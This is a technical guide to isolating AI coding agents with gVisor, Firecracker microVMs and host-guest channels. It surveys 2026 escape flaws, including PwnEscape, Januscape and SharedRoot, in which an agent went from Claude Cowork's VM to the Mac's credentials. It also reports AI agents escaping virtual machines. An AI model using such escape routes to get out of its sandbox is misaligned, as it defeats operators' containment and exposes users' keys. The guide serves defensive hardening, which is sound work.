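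When a program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without involving the host kernel. When a program waits for data from another program in the sandbox, the Sentry may make its own call to the host kernel to pause a thread. It never passes a program's call through to the host kernel. Programs in the sandbox can't use a Linux feature unless gVisor's developers have rewritten it.

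The Gofer is a separate process that handles files from outside the sandbox. According to gVisor's introduction, the Sentry can't open such files directly, so it sends requests for them to the Gofer.

Something also has to catch each system call before the host kernel acts on it. gVisor's *Platform Guide* describes three ways of doing this, called platforms:

- **Systrap**, the default since mid-2023, uses a seccomp filter in an unusual way. The filter makes the host kernel send the program a signal instead of carrying out the call, and the signal hands control to the Sentry. This needs no virtualization hardware, so it works in an ordinary rented virtual machine.
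- **KVM** uses the processor's virtualization features. It is the fastest choice on a physical machine but often slower than Systrap inside a virtual one.
- **ptrace**, the old default, relies on a Linux debugging feature. It is slow, and the project no longer supports it.

### Opening one file

Suppose an agent's test opens `settings.json` in `/workspace`, a project folder that the operator has mounted:

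1. The test makes the system call for opening a file. Systrap intercepts it and hands control to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry reads the file name from the test's memory and works out where the file is. For a file that exists only inside the sandbox, such as one in `/proc`, the Sentry handles the request alone.
3. This file comes from the host, so the Sentry sends a request to the Gofer over a connection that runsc set up at the start.
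4. The Gofer opens the file and can pass the Sentry a file descriptor, which is a handle to an open file.
5. The Sentry records the handle in its own table and gives the test a number that refers to it. When the test reads the file, the Sentry uses the handle to fetch the contents.

An option called directfs lets the Sentry open host files itself, which avoids going through the Gofer. The Sentry's own filter then has to permit opening files, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry can reach more of the host kernel. Operators who want the stricter separation should check whether directfs is on.

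The `runsc do` command is a shortcut for trying out gVisor. It should never run an agent's code on a developer's machine, because it gives the sandbox read-only access to the host's whole file system, including any SSH keys.

### Why an attacker needs two bugs

gVisor (2019) counted 237 system calls implemented in the Sentry, which could itself use at most 68 of the host's. The Sentry has since come to implement more. In April 2024, gVisor's compatibility table listed 274 of 350 calls for Intel and AMD processors as at least partly implemented, and in July 2026 its table for ARM listed 250 of 294. The added calls let more programs run, but they also give attackers more Sentry code to search for mistakes.

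An attacker who exploits a bug in the Sentry can gain control of it, but not of the host. *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (Voznika, 2020) lists the restrictions on the Sentry. It runs as an unprivileged user with no capabilities, and its root folder contains only `/proc`. A seccomp filter stops it from starting programs, opening files or creating sockets, and checks the arguments of the system calls it may make. To take over the host, the attacker therefore needs a second bug, in the part of the host kernel that those calls reach. The Sentry and the host kernel share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to work on both. Voznika argues that an attacker who controls the Sentry has less access to the host than code in an ordinary container has from the start.

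The argument has gaps. Some attacks need no system call because they exploit how the host kernel reacts to an unusual processor instruction. gVisor's documentation gives the example of the POPSS flaw, which also affected the Xen hypervisor. An attacker in the Sentry can also write arbitrary packets to the network, which Voznika concedes is more exposure than the developers would like. In Kubernetes, all the containers in a pod share one Sentry, so a single bug may be enough for an attacker to move between containers. Agents working for different customers should therefore have separate pods.

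### The record

An early flaw (CVE-2018-16359) was in the second layer. In versions before August 23, 2018, the Sentry's filter permitted the `renameat` call, so an attacker could rename files on the host.

Two years later gVisor contained a real kernel bug. CVE-2020-14386 was in a fast way of receiving network packets through memory that the kernel shares with a program. The program could have the kernel reserve space before each packet. If it requested too much, a number overflowed and the kernel wrote up to ten bytes outside the shared memory. Voznika gives several reasons why this failed in gVisor:

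- The developers had never implemented that way of receiving packets.
- gVisor turns off raw sockets, which the attack needs, unless an administrator turns them on. Granting CAP_NET_RAW alone isn't enough.
- If the Sentry had contained the same mistake, Go's bounds checks would probably have stopped the write.

Brewer (2020) reports in *gVisor* that the flaw didn't affect customers of Google's gVisor-based products. Both accounts come from Google, but the first reason doesn't depend on trusting the company, because code can't exploit a missing feature.

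The same reasoning applies to Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. Google Cloud's GKE bulletins list GKE Sandbox, Google's gVisor option for Kubernetes, as unaffected by both, and by four other kernel flaws announced between April 28 and May 14, 2026. These are the vendor's statements, not published tests, but gVisor's design supports them. Copy Fail needs the host kernel to open an encryption socket, and in the normal configuration the Sentry can't open new sockets on the host. The published Dirty Frag attacks need a host namespace or an RxRPC socket, and the Sentry handles requests for both itself.

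gVisor can map host files into a sandbox, so code in a plain container on an unpatched machine might still use Copy Fail to alter a file that the sandbox also reads.

Other flaws have affected the software around the Sentry. OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) describes one in runsc, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. A process started with root-like permissions and kept them until it first created another process, so unprivileged users could open restricted files. The description doesn't mention an escape to the host. GCVE's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) records no known exploitation and lists the release of March 19, 2025, as unaffected.

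In June 2026 Google announced several flaws in containerd, the program that manages containers on its Kubernetes machines. One could let an image's labels run a command on the host. Another could add host folders and devices to a container restored from a saved copy. containerd processes these labels and settings before it starts gVisor, so Google Cloud warns that GKE Sandbox doesn't protect against them. An attacker needs permission to create pods, so an agent platform shouldn't give its agents that permission.

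Voznika writes that the developers can't guarantee there will never be an escape.

### Speed and memory

Calculations should run at close to normal speed, because gVisor intercepts only system calls and page faults, while the rest of the program runs directly on the processor. System calls are slower because each one requires a switch to the Sentry, and if the Sentry then makes a host call, the host kernel checks that call against the filter (Perot, 2024, *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*). Opening a file may also involve the Gofer. Package installs and builds are likely to slow down most, because they open thousands of small files and start many short-lived programs.

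The best-known measurements of gVisor's overhead date from 2019, when researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that system calls were 2.2 times slower under gVisor, memory allocation 2.5 times, large downloads 2.8 times and opening files 216 times. These figures are a poor guide to a current installation because Systrap became the default in 2023. An operator can get a better estimate by timing a clean package install and a full build under both runc and runsc.

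gVisor takes memory from the host as programs need it and can give it back while the sandbox is running. gVisor's developers contrast this with virtual machines, which reserve resources in advance and have to start a full Linux kernel. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises "orders of magnitude" more sandboxes per machine. That may be true of sandboxes that sit idle while a model is thinking, but a compiler that needs 4 GB needs it under either system.

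An operator can also save an idle sandbox to disk, including its running programs and their memory, and restore it later. In tests published in November 2026, gVisor's developers restored a 2 GiB sandbox from a slow disk in 939 milliseconds, down from 5,106. When the saved copy was already in the host's page cache, restoring it took 71 milliseconds.

### What fails to run

The most useful evidence on compatibility comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, describe running 74,379 test cases from ten collections of coding tasks under both runc and gVisor. They then fixed many of the differences they found. gVisor's blog gives the full results, including these:

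| Collection | Cases | Passed in runc | Passed in gVisor, before fixes | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100% | 94.38% | 97.75% |

gVisor's small lead in the first row doesn't mean that it runs code more correctly than Linux does. Many of the tests pass or fail partly by chance. The total also hides differences between collections, because SWE-smith supplies more than half the cases. In terminal-bench2, two of the 89 tasks still failed after the fixes.

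A few causes accounted for many of the failures. gVisor didn't implement `copy_file_range`, which copies data between files, and didn't notify programs when another program emptied a file they were watching. Some system information files in `/proc` and `/sys` were missing. One bug made tmux, a terminal program that many agents use, keep a processor core 96.6% busy even when idle. gVisor now includes more than ten of Tencent's fixes, so an old release will have problems that a current one doesn't.

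Other failures only looked like gVisor's fault. An Android project's build often failed in gVisor because one part of it was deleting a folder while another was still writing there. The same build failed in five of seven attempts under runc. gVisor's slower system calls can make such timing bugs more frequent, so Tan and colleagues advise repeating any failed test under runc before blaming the sandbox. For code nobody has read, that comparison belongs on a disposable machine. They also give advice for particular tools:

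| Tool | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gradle | Cleaning and testing at the same time | Run them as separate steps |
| CMake | Timing bugs in parallel builds | Run fewer jobs at once |
| Maven | Downloads that time out or get refused | Fill the local package cache beforehand |
| sbt (Scala) | Slow starts and deep call stacks | Allow a larger stack and a longer first compilation |
| pip and pytest | A processor count that differs from the sandbox's quota | Check the quota before relying on the count |
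| Cargo, npm and yarn | Few | Usually nothing |

gVisor's compatibility list includes Claude Code, PostgreSQL, MySQL and Redis among the programs that work. Running Docker inside a sandbox works only with limitations. systemd, which manages background services on most Linux systems, still needs an experimental option. Network tools such as ping and tcpdump may fail because raw sockets are off. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* warns that its usual way of forwarding a port directly to a pod doesn't work with gVisor and supplies a router instead. The list of exceptions will never be complete. gVisor's *Applications* admits that there "always will be" missing features and bugs, and that trying a program is the only real way to find out.

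### Who runs agent code in it

Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes on claude.ai in gVisor containers, on separate infrastructure, with files that last for one session. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products had "been dependable" and that a proxy it had built itself was the part that failed. Its engineers had concentrated their reviews on the newer software around gVisor, reasoning that skilled attackers had been testing gVisor itself since long before coding agents existed. This is good evidence from a large service, but it doesn't show how much gVisor contributed, because an attacker who escaped it would still have faced the limits on the surrounding infrastructure.

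Several platforms offer gVisor to other developers. Anyscale's *Announcing native sandboxing in Ray* describes sandboxes that use gVisor for isolation. Ray is a system for spreading work across many machines. Modal, a cloud company, runs agents' training environments in either virtual machines or gVisor. Google's Cloud Run and DigitalOcean's App Platform use gVisor for customers' programs in general.

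### gVisor or a microVM?

gVisor and microVMs both put a second kernel between the code and the host, and people who sell or maintain one tend to find weaknesses in the other.

The argument for microVMs is that the processor helps enforce the boundary. *What is gVisor*, a guide by the cloud platform Northflank, argues that gVisor workloads don't get their own guest kernel or virtual hardware, even on the KVM platform, and that microVMs are the stronger choice when customers may be actively attacking each other. gVisor's own security guide calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation" but objects to their cost. The Sentry also has to imitate a huge and growing range of Linux behavior. Support for systemd alone required several major new kernel interfaces.

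gVisor's developers object not only to the host code that imitates devices but also to the virtual machine monitor, which often runs without a sandbox, so an attacker who breaks it may get unrestricted access. That is a fair criticism of some virtual machines, but a weaker one of Firecracker, which has a strict system call filter of its own.

Neither gVisor's advocates nor those of microVMs have shown that their boundary fails less often in practice. Copy Fail didn't settle the question, because Google reported no effect on gVisor and Srnka reported none on E2B's microVMs. InfoQ quotes Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd recommending either gVisor or microVMs for untrusted code.

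The choice between gVisor and a virtual machine often depends on the host. Many rented virtual machines don't let customers start virtual machines inside them, but gVisor still works there. Tencent chose gVisor partly for this reason, and partly because it fitted the company's existing Docker and Kubernetes systems and made graphics processors easier to use. An agent that has to load kernel modules or use Linux features that the Sentry lacks needs a virtual machine with a real Linux kernel.

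## Firecracker and other microVMs

gVisor answers system calls in an ordinary program. A microVM runs a complete Linux kernel as its guest and relies on the processor to keep that kernel out of the host's memory. Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes, calls microVMs the standard way for agents to run untrusted code. They are among the strongest boundaries available for this, but in November 2026 researchers got out of a Firecracker microVM and ran code as root on the host.

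### How a microVM runs code

1. A Firecracker process on the host sets aside some memory, loads the guest kernel into it and starts one thread for each virtual processor.
2. Each thread asks KVM, in the host's kernel, to run the guest. KVM switches the processor into a special mode, in which the guest's kernel and programs run directly on it.
3. The processor translates every memory address the guest uses through a table that KVM maintains. The table contains only the guest's own memory, so no address leads anywhere else on the host.
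4. When the guest needs something from outside, such as data from its disk, the processor stops the guest and returns to KVM. KVM handles some of these requests itself and passes the rest to Firecracker.

The guest kernel handles most system calls itself. If an agent's test opens `settings.json`, the guest kernel looks for the file on its virtual disk. If the contents aren't in its page cache, it requests blocks of that disk by number, and Firecracker reads them from an image file on the host. Unlike gVisor's Sentry, Firecracker never has to interpret file names or permissions.

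Firecracker has five basic virtual devices and a few optional ones. The basic devices are a network card, a disk, a direct channel to programs on the host, a text console, and a keyboard controller that can only shut the machine down.

A companion program called the jailer restricts the Firecracker process itself. The jailer starts as root and gives the process its own root directory, namespaces, resource limits and unprivileged user ID, as antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) describes. It then drops its privileges and replaces itself with Firecracker, so no privileged helper keeps running beside the microVM.

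### What an attacker has to break

Code that attacks Firecracker through its virtual devices has to get through these layers in order:

1. **The guest kernel**, unless the code already runs as root in the guest. In Docker Sandboxes, for example, the agent is root from the start so that it can install packages and build images.
2. **Firecracker**, for example with a malformed request to a virtual device.
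3. **The jail.** The attacker now controls an unprivileged process that can see very few files and make few system calls.
4. **The host kernel**, through one of those remaining calls.

An attacker can bypass Firecracker and its jail by exploiting a flaw in KVM, which is part of the host kernel. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, pointed out that an operator can sandbox a virtual machine monitor but not KVM. The same is true of any other part of the host kernel that processes data from the guest, including its network code. The most serious escapes of 2026 exploited the host kernel directly.

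### Boot time and overhead

The 2020 Firecracker paper by Agache and colleagues reported a boot time of about 125 ms and a memory overhead of less than 5 MiB for each microVM. The Firecracker project still advertises both figures, along with a rate of up to 150 new microVMs per second on one host. AWS also rents out Firecracker microVMs directly as Lambda MicroVMs, which can suspend when idle and keep their memory and disk for up to eight hours.

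These figures leave out most of what an agent needs. The 125 ms is the boot time of a minimal guest, before any database or development server starts. The 5 MiB is the monitor's overhead, and the guest kernel, its page cache and the agent's programs need more memory.

### Firecracker, QEMU and the rest

| Software | Virtual machine monitor | Hypervisor | Virtual devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Its own, in Rust | KVM | Five basic ones |
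| Cloud Hypervisor | Its own, in Rust | KVM or Microsoft's | More than Firecracker, plus direct access to physical devices |
| QEMU | Its own, mostly in C | KVM, Apple's, Microsoft's and others | Hundreds to choose from |
| Kata Containers | A choice, including the three above | Usually KVM | Those of the chosen monitor |
| Docker Sandboxes | Docker's own | KVM on Linux, Apple's on Macs, Microsoft's on Windows | No published count found |

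Kata Containers is a container runtime that runs each container or pod inside a virtual machine. Its attack surface depends heavily on which virtual machine monitor the operator selects, so a description of its isolation is incomplete without naming the monitor.

Comparable code sizes are available for only some of these. According to the 2020 paper, QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code and Firecracker about 50,000. KVM, which is also part of the isolation boundary, had another 120,000, more than twice as many as Firecracker. The counts are old, but the proportions help explain why the boundary as a whole isn't small even though the monitor is.

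The number of devices matters because each one is code that the guest can attack. A 2026 bug report, *[Security] lsi53c895a*, describes a flaw in QEMU's emulated SCSI disk controller through which a guest driver could make QEMU read and write outside the memory set aside for a request. The reporter used this to run a harmless command on the host. Firecracker has no such controller. A QEMU guest can attack only the devices in its own configuration, so an operator can remove much of this risk by choosing QEMU's `microvm` machine type, which omits most devices.

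Writing the monitor in Rust also helps. Wilhelm expected Rust to prevent the large majority of the bugs researchers had found in monitors written in C, but not mistakes in a monitor's logic or in its use of KVM. QEMU has continued to have security problems. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports tests in which AI agents escaped from ordinary virtual machines, while Firecracker provided some containment.

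### Why Copy Fail stays in the guest

Copy Fail lets a program change the kernel's cached copy of a file that the program has permission only to read. In a microVM, the program's system calls go to the guest kernel, so the program changes the guest's page cache. The attacker can become root in the guest, but the host's copy of runc and every other host program stay unchanged.

Two microVMs can start from the same read-only disk image without exposing each other, unlike two containers built on the same image layer. Each guest kernel loads its own copy of Python's library files into memory, so altering that copy in one guest does not affect the other.

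The public evidence for this comes mostly from companies that sell the technology. Srnka, E2B's head of engineering, argued the day after the disclosure that E2B's sandboxes were safe, but reported no test. Besides pointing to the separate kernels, he said that E2B builds its own guest kernels without the encryption interface that Copy Fail needs, so the attack should fail even inside the guest. *Dirty Frag: a kernel zero-day vs. container and microVM sandboxes*, a post by a team that runs untrusted code, reports that the team tried the similar Dirty Frag attack on a deliberately unpatched kernel and that the team's isolation boundary held. An independent test would be better evidence, but the explanation follows from how virtual machines work.

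The guest kernel still needs updates. Most of the escapes below require root in the guest, and an agent running there as an ordinary user could use Copy Fail to become root.

### Flaws found in 2026

| Flaw | Made public | Where it was | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1386 | January | Firecracker's jailer | Access to the jailer's folder on the host |
| CVE-2026-5747 | April | Firecracker | Root in the guest, an optional setting and further conditions |
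| ITScape, CVE-2026-46316 | June | KVM on ARM | Root in the guest |
| Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 | July | KVM on Intel and AMD | Root in the guest and nested virtualization |
| Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561 | August | KVM on Intel and AMD | The same, plus a further condition on Intel |
| PwnEscape, CVE-2026-99999 | October | The host kernel's network code | Control of the guest |

Nested virtualization means letting a virtual machine run virtual machines of its own.

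### Firecracker and its jailer

CVE-2026-5747 was a flaw in Firecracker's code for connecting virtual devices through PCI, the standard way of attaching devices in a PC. A guest could write outside the intended memory by changing a device's settings after the device had started. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a root user in the guest could crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host. Running code also required preconditions "such as the use of a custom guest kernel or specific snapshot configurations".

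The PCI connection is off unless the operator starts Firecracker with `--enable-pci`. Operators who turned it on for speed could turn it off again and accept slower disk and network access, or install version 1.14.4 or 1.15.1. AWS reports that none of its own services were affected. The custom-kernel condition may be less unusual than it sounds, since E2B builds its own kernels, but AWS doesn't explain which kernel changes would matter.

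In CVE-2026-1386, the jailer could follow a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) while preparing a jail as root, and overwrite a file elsewhere on the host. The basic cause, as in several of runc's flaws, was that a privileged program set up the boundary using files that someone else could change.

An attacker needed access to the jailer's folder on the host, so code confined to a guest could not normally exploit the flaw by itself. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) lists 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 as the fixed versions and recommends that anyone who can't upgrade restrict the folder to trusted users.

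A few months before September, Firecracker's developers fixed a related mistake that affected only ARM machines. antiTree explains that the jailer wrote a file inside the jail and then changed its owner, without checking at either step that the path still led to the same file. Jails should therefore be in folders that only the service managing the microVMs can change.

### Three escapes through KVM

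Hyunwoo Kim, who published Dirty Frag in May, disclosed a KVM escape in each of the next three months.

The first flaw, **ITScape**, was in KVM's emulation of part of an ARM interrupt controller, the hardware that signals a processor when a device needs attention. If a guest made two changes to the emulated controller at the right moment, KVM could free the same memory twice. An attacker could use this to run commands as root on the host. The flaw entered Linux in April 2024 and was fixed in June 2026. In *ITScape*, Kim published a demonstration that still needed adapting to a real cloud, but withheld a version that worked in one.

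Firecracker's small set of devices gave no protection here, because the vulnerable controller was in the host's kernel. Nanos (2026), in *When the bug is real but the path isn't*, tested several monitors on an ARM computer and found that QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and recent versions of Firecracker all gave guests access to it. Firecracker's developers had added the controller in version 1.13.0 to prepare for PCI devices. The flawed PCI code behind CVE-2026-5747 first appeared in the same version, so adding PCI gave guests two new things to attack. Nanos reproduced the escape with the kernel's address randomization turned off, which makes an attack easier.

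**Januscape**, a bug in KVM, had been in Linux since August 2010. To support nested virtualization, KVM keeps extra tables that track a guest's memory. When KVM needed one of these tables, it looked for an existing one with the right address but did not check its type. This corrupted KVM's records (The Hacker News, 2026). The host's kernel usually detected the corruption and shut down, taking every virtual machine on the computer with it. Less often, the kernel wrote to memory it had already released, and an attacker could use that to take control of the host.

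The researcher's own announcement, *Januscape* (Kim, 2026), indicates that he had a full exploit but did not release it. He attached only a program that crashes the host, but said he had successfully used the flaw in kvmCTF, Google's reward program for KVM exploits, which pays up to $250,000 for a full escape. Other accounts differ on whether a full exploit became public. Cozystack's *Security Advisory* says the disclosure came with "a working exploit", while Arnold (2026), writing for Ubuntu in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, says only that some reports claim a full exploit exists.

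**Zapscape** was a separate mistake in the same memory-tracking code. This time Kim published a full demonstration in *Zapscape*, which ended with a root-owned file on the host. It targeted an emulated AMD processor, and he described adapting it to a real cloud as "not a difficult task". On Intel processors, the attack also requires the host to offer guests two specific page-table formats. The Hacker News reported no claim of real attacks when the flaw became public.

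Turning off nested virtualization for guests blocks Januscape and Zapscape, and few coding agents need to start their own virtual machines. On Linux, the setting is KVM's `nested` option. According to Cozystack's advisory, it was on by default in Cozystack's systems, so operators should check it. ARM hosts need the ITScape fix, since this setting doesn't affect that flaw.

Januscape and Zapscape can also affect machines that run no virtual machines. Some distributions, including Red Hat's, let any user open `/dev/kvm`, the file through which programs use KVM, so a local user can start a virtual machine and exploit the flaws to become root. Arnold writes that an ordinary container lacks the permissions for this but a privileged one may have them. An operator who passes `/dev/kvm` into a container, perhaps to run an Android emulator, removes that protection.

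### PwnEscape and the host's network code

On August 18, 2026, Vercel offered researchers a share of $1 million for breaking out of its sandboxes. Each sandbox was a Firecracker microVM with a container inside it. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that within three days his team found a way to read the host's memory, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis of Linux's source code. The team saw no mistakes in Vercel's configuration.

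The flaw was in how the host's kernel handled packets from a guest:

1. To save work, a guest can send a packet with an unfinished checksum, a number for detecting transmission errors. It also tells the host where in the packet to write the result.
2. The host's kernel checked the packet's header and accepted it.
3. When the kernel later filled in the checksum, it didn't make sure that the chosen position came after the header. A malicious guest could make it overwrite two bytes of the header it had already checked.
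4. The code that splits large packets then misjudged the header's length, which exposed host memory to the guest.

Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026) traces the bug to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008, and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Neither KVM nor Firecracker contained it.

A complete escape took longer to demonstrate. In October, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported that the team had read host memory from Vercel's live sandboxes but had run code on a host only in lab tests. In November, Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* demonstrated an attack in which a guest used its access to the host's memory to find the Firecracker process and change what one of its threads would do next. This gave the team root on the host, and the microVM kept running normally.

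This attack is stronger evidence than Januscape against relying on a microVM alone, because it didn't depend on nested virtualization or another feature that an agent's sandbox could do without. A microVM host therefore needs kernel updates and restarts as promptly as a container host does. A plain container still isn't the better choice, since code in a container can call the host's network code directly.

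Another update for this flaw is likely. The kernel developers describe the October fix as an additional safeguard and say that a more complete check on incoming packets "needs more work".

### Processor side channels

A guest that can't read the host's memory directly may still be able to infer some of it from the processor's behavior. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape (CVE-2025-40300), an attack that exploits the way a processor guesses what a program will do next. A malicious guest could use it to extract secrets from the host's unmodified virtualization software in its default configuration. Briefly's *VMSCAPE Spectre vulnerability leaks cloud secrets* lists AMD's Zen processors and Intel's Coffee Lake as affected.

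Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* says that the software fix has little effect on speed and that a real attack on modern servers is unlikely. The judgment about attacks rests partly on AMD and Intel features that encrypt a virtual machine's memory, which a particular server may not use. For most people running coding agents, side channels are a reason to install processor and kernel updates. A service that holds especially valuable secrets can also give each customer a separate physical machine.

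### Where microVMs are awkward

Firecracker needs KVM, which many rented virtual machines can't run. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Vercel runs its sandboxes on whole physical machines from AWS, which avoids the problem at a higher minimum price. Where a provider allows nested virtualization, the extra layer of address translation may slow memory-heavy work. The operator can still turn off KVM's `nested` option inside the rented machine, which prevents the agents' microVMs from starting their own virtual machines but still lets the rented machine run microVMs.

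Firecracker doesn't give guests direct access to physical hardware, including GPUs, so it doesn't suit agents that train models or test GPU code. QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor can give a guest a GPU, usually the whole device, and Kata Containers can use either one.

**Memory.** Separate page caches confine Copy Fail to one guest, but they also use more memory, because ten guests that load the same compiler keep ten copies of it. A guest may also keep memory after its programs have finished, unless the operator sets up the optional balloon device, which returns unused memory to the host. Docker Sandboxes also uses extra disk space, because its sandboxes don't share image layers.

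Firecracker doesn't run on macOS because it needs KVM, which macOS lacks. On Macs, Docker Sandboxes uses Apple's hypervisor, so the KVM flaws above don't affect it. UTM, a popular Mac program for running virtual machines, can use QEMU. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes a QEMU escape, found with the help of AI, that also works against UTM.

A microVM on a Mac needn't be slow. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) reports that building the same website with Docker took 1 minute 45 seconds normally and 1 minute 29 seconds in a sandbox. Both builds ran in a virtual machine, and Docker treats the difference as noise. It also warns that startup delays add up for anyone who creates dozens of sandboxes a minute.

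One tool in that build failed in the sandbox because it expected 4 KB memory pages and the guest used 16 KB pages. The website had already built correctly, but the error made the whole build appear to have failed, and finding the cause took half an hour. An agent could easily spend longer trying to fix code that already works, so it's worth running a project's full build in the sandbox once before giving the agent a task.

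## Shared folders, sockets and network proxies

Files, network traffic and connections to host programs still have to cross a microVM's boundary. A program on the host handles each of these and takes requests from unreviewed code. An attacker who finds a bug in that program can escape the microVM without attacking the hypervisor.

### How the channels work

**virtio-fs** shares a host folder with a guest. The guest requests files by name, rather than reading blocks as it would from a virtual disk. When a program in the guest opens a shared file, the guest kernel sends the request to a file server on the host, which opens the real file under its own account and returns the contents. The host kernel checks only the server's permissions, so the server must keep every guest request inside the shared folder.

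**A socket relay** connects programs in the guest to programs on the host. Programs on one computer can communicate through a Unix-domain socket, such as the Docker socket, which has a path like a file's. A guest program can't connect to a host socket directly because it runs on a different kernel. The relay listens in the guest, connects to the host socket and passes data between the two.

**A filtering proxy** controls network access by checking the name of each site against a list, as in Claude Code's process sandbox. If the connection is encrypted, the proxy can normally read the site's name but not what the program sends. To check the contents, it has to decrypt the traffic, which works only if programs in the guest trust the proxy's certificate.

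### Following links and checking too early

A recurring mistake in software that shares folders between a host and a guest involves symbolic links. A link in a shared folder can point to the user's .ssh folder. A guest program that opens the link finds no keys, because the guest kernel looks up the path in the guest's own filesystem. But if a host program opens it, the host kernel follows it to the user's real keys.

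According to Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP*, a command running in Claude Code's process sandbox could create a link to a location outside the workspace. Claude Code's own process, which runs outside the sandbox, would later write through that link.

The other mistake is to check a path and then use it while the guest can still change it. CVE-2026-79994, a flaw in Docker Sandboxes' socket relay, shows how this works:

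1. Code in the guest asks for a connection to a socket in a subfolder of the shared workspace.
2. The relay checks the path and finds that it is inside the workspace.
3. The guest replaces the subfolder with a link to a folder elsewhere on the host.
4. The relay connects using the same path, and the host's kernel follows the link to a different socket.

The guest can then use whatever that socket offers. If it belonged to the host's Docker service, that could include starting containers.

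Anthropic advises developers to resolve links before they validate a path. This catches a link that already exists, but not one that appears after the check. The fix for a similar race in Docker's copy command is stronger. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41568* explains that code in a container could swap part of a path for a link and make Docker create empty files or folders anywhere on the host, as root. For example, an empty folder in place of Docker's settings file stops Docker from restarting. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41568*, Docker now opens the container's root folder once and performs every operation through that handle, which blocks any link that leads outside the folder, even one swapped in after the check.

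### SharedRoot

On July 23, 2026, the security company Accomplish AI published SharedRoot, an escape from Claude Cowork's local virtual machine on a Mac. It needed no mistake in the hypervisor or the file server. The researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message, and the agent did the rest:

1. The agent's code ran in the Linux guest as an ordinary user who could see only the connected folder.
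2. It exploited CVE-2026-46331, known as "pedit COW", a flaw in the kernel's traffic-control code. Like Copy Fail, it let a program write to cached pages that it should only have been able to read.
3. A privileged helper in the guest, coworkd, ran a program that the code had altered, which gave the code root in the guest.
4. Root in the guest could use a writable virtio-fs mount of the whole host file system.

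The agent could now read and write whatever the logged-in Mac user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Anthropic had meant only the guest's root user to have the mount that allowed this. In effect, the security of the host's files depended on the guest kernel, so a kernel flaw that should have affected only the guest exposed the Mac.

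Two months earlier, Anthropic had described a narrower mount, saying that Cowork mounted the user's workspace and .claude folder and that "nothing else on the host is visible." That was true for the session's ordinary user but, according to Accomplish AI, not for root. Anthropic was describing Cowork's first version, so the wider mount may have come later. But in October, Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg similarly said that the old Cowork mapped in only the data that users had explicitly added (quoted in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*).

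Reports conflict on whether Anthropic patched the flaw, and both versions trace back to The Hacker News. 9to5Mac quotes it as saying that about 500,000 Mac users were affected "prior to it being patched". The Next Web cites the same outlet as reporting that Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* attributes that classification to Accomplish AI and says that no specific patch followed. Linux's developers fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, and the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. Rieseberg attributed the move to the local machine's demands on disk, battery and speed, and to users' wish to keep work running with the laptop closed, and didn't present it as a security fix.

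Anyone who still runs Cowork locally should therefore assume that the mount is there. SOCRadar found no confirmed use of SharedRoot by attackers, and the attack also needs a guest kernel without the June fix. Accomplish AI recommends several changes, such as disabling unprivileged user namespaces in the guest. The most useful, quoted in TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, is to share only the connected folders, or at least to make the mount read-only, so that an attacker with root in the guest "has nothing to land on". Most of these settings are in the guest that Anthropic supplies, so ordinary users probably can't change them.

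In the new version, the virtual machine requests each file it needs from the desktop app. This removes the shared file system, but the app, which runs on the host, must now reject links and paths that lead outside the user's chosen folders.

### Twelve flaws in Docker Sandboxes

By mid-November 2026, stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* (2026) listed twelve vulnerabilities in Docker's microVM product for that year. Two concern how its proxy handles credentials. The table shows the other ten.

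| Flaw | Severity | Where it was | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-77179 | 9.4 | Shared folders, on Macs | The file server followed a link out of the workspace |
| CVE-2026-79994 | 8.7 | Socket relay | The guest could change a path after the check |
| CVE-2026-103916 | 8.4 | Copy command | A link in the workspace could redirect a copy that the user started |
| CVE-2026-126329 | 7.3 | Control service | When run as root, it could trust settings that another local user controlled |
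| CVE-2026-17106 | 7.1 | Unpacking of copied files | Links in an archive could lead outside the destination |
| CVE-2026-121614 | 7.1 | Git commands on the host | Git ran a program named in the repository's settings |
| CVE-2026-18171 | 5.7 | Shared folders | "Read-only" folders stayed writable |
| CVE-2026-12039 | 5.7 | Name lookups | The list of allowed sites didn't apply to them |
| CVE-2026-12539 | 5.1 | Network filter | A block on ICMP, the protocol behind ping, lapsed after a restart |
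| CVE-2026-126330 | 2.4 | Published ports | A port that the user had closed could reopen |

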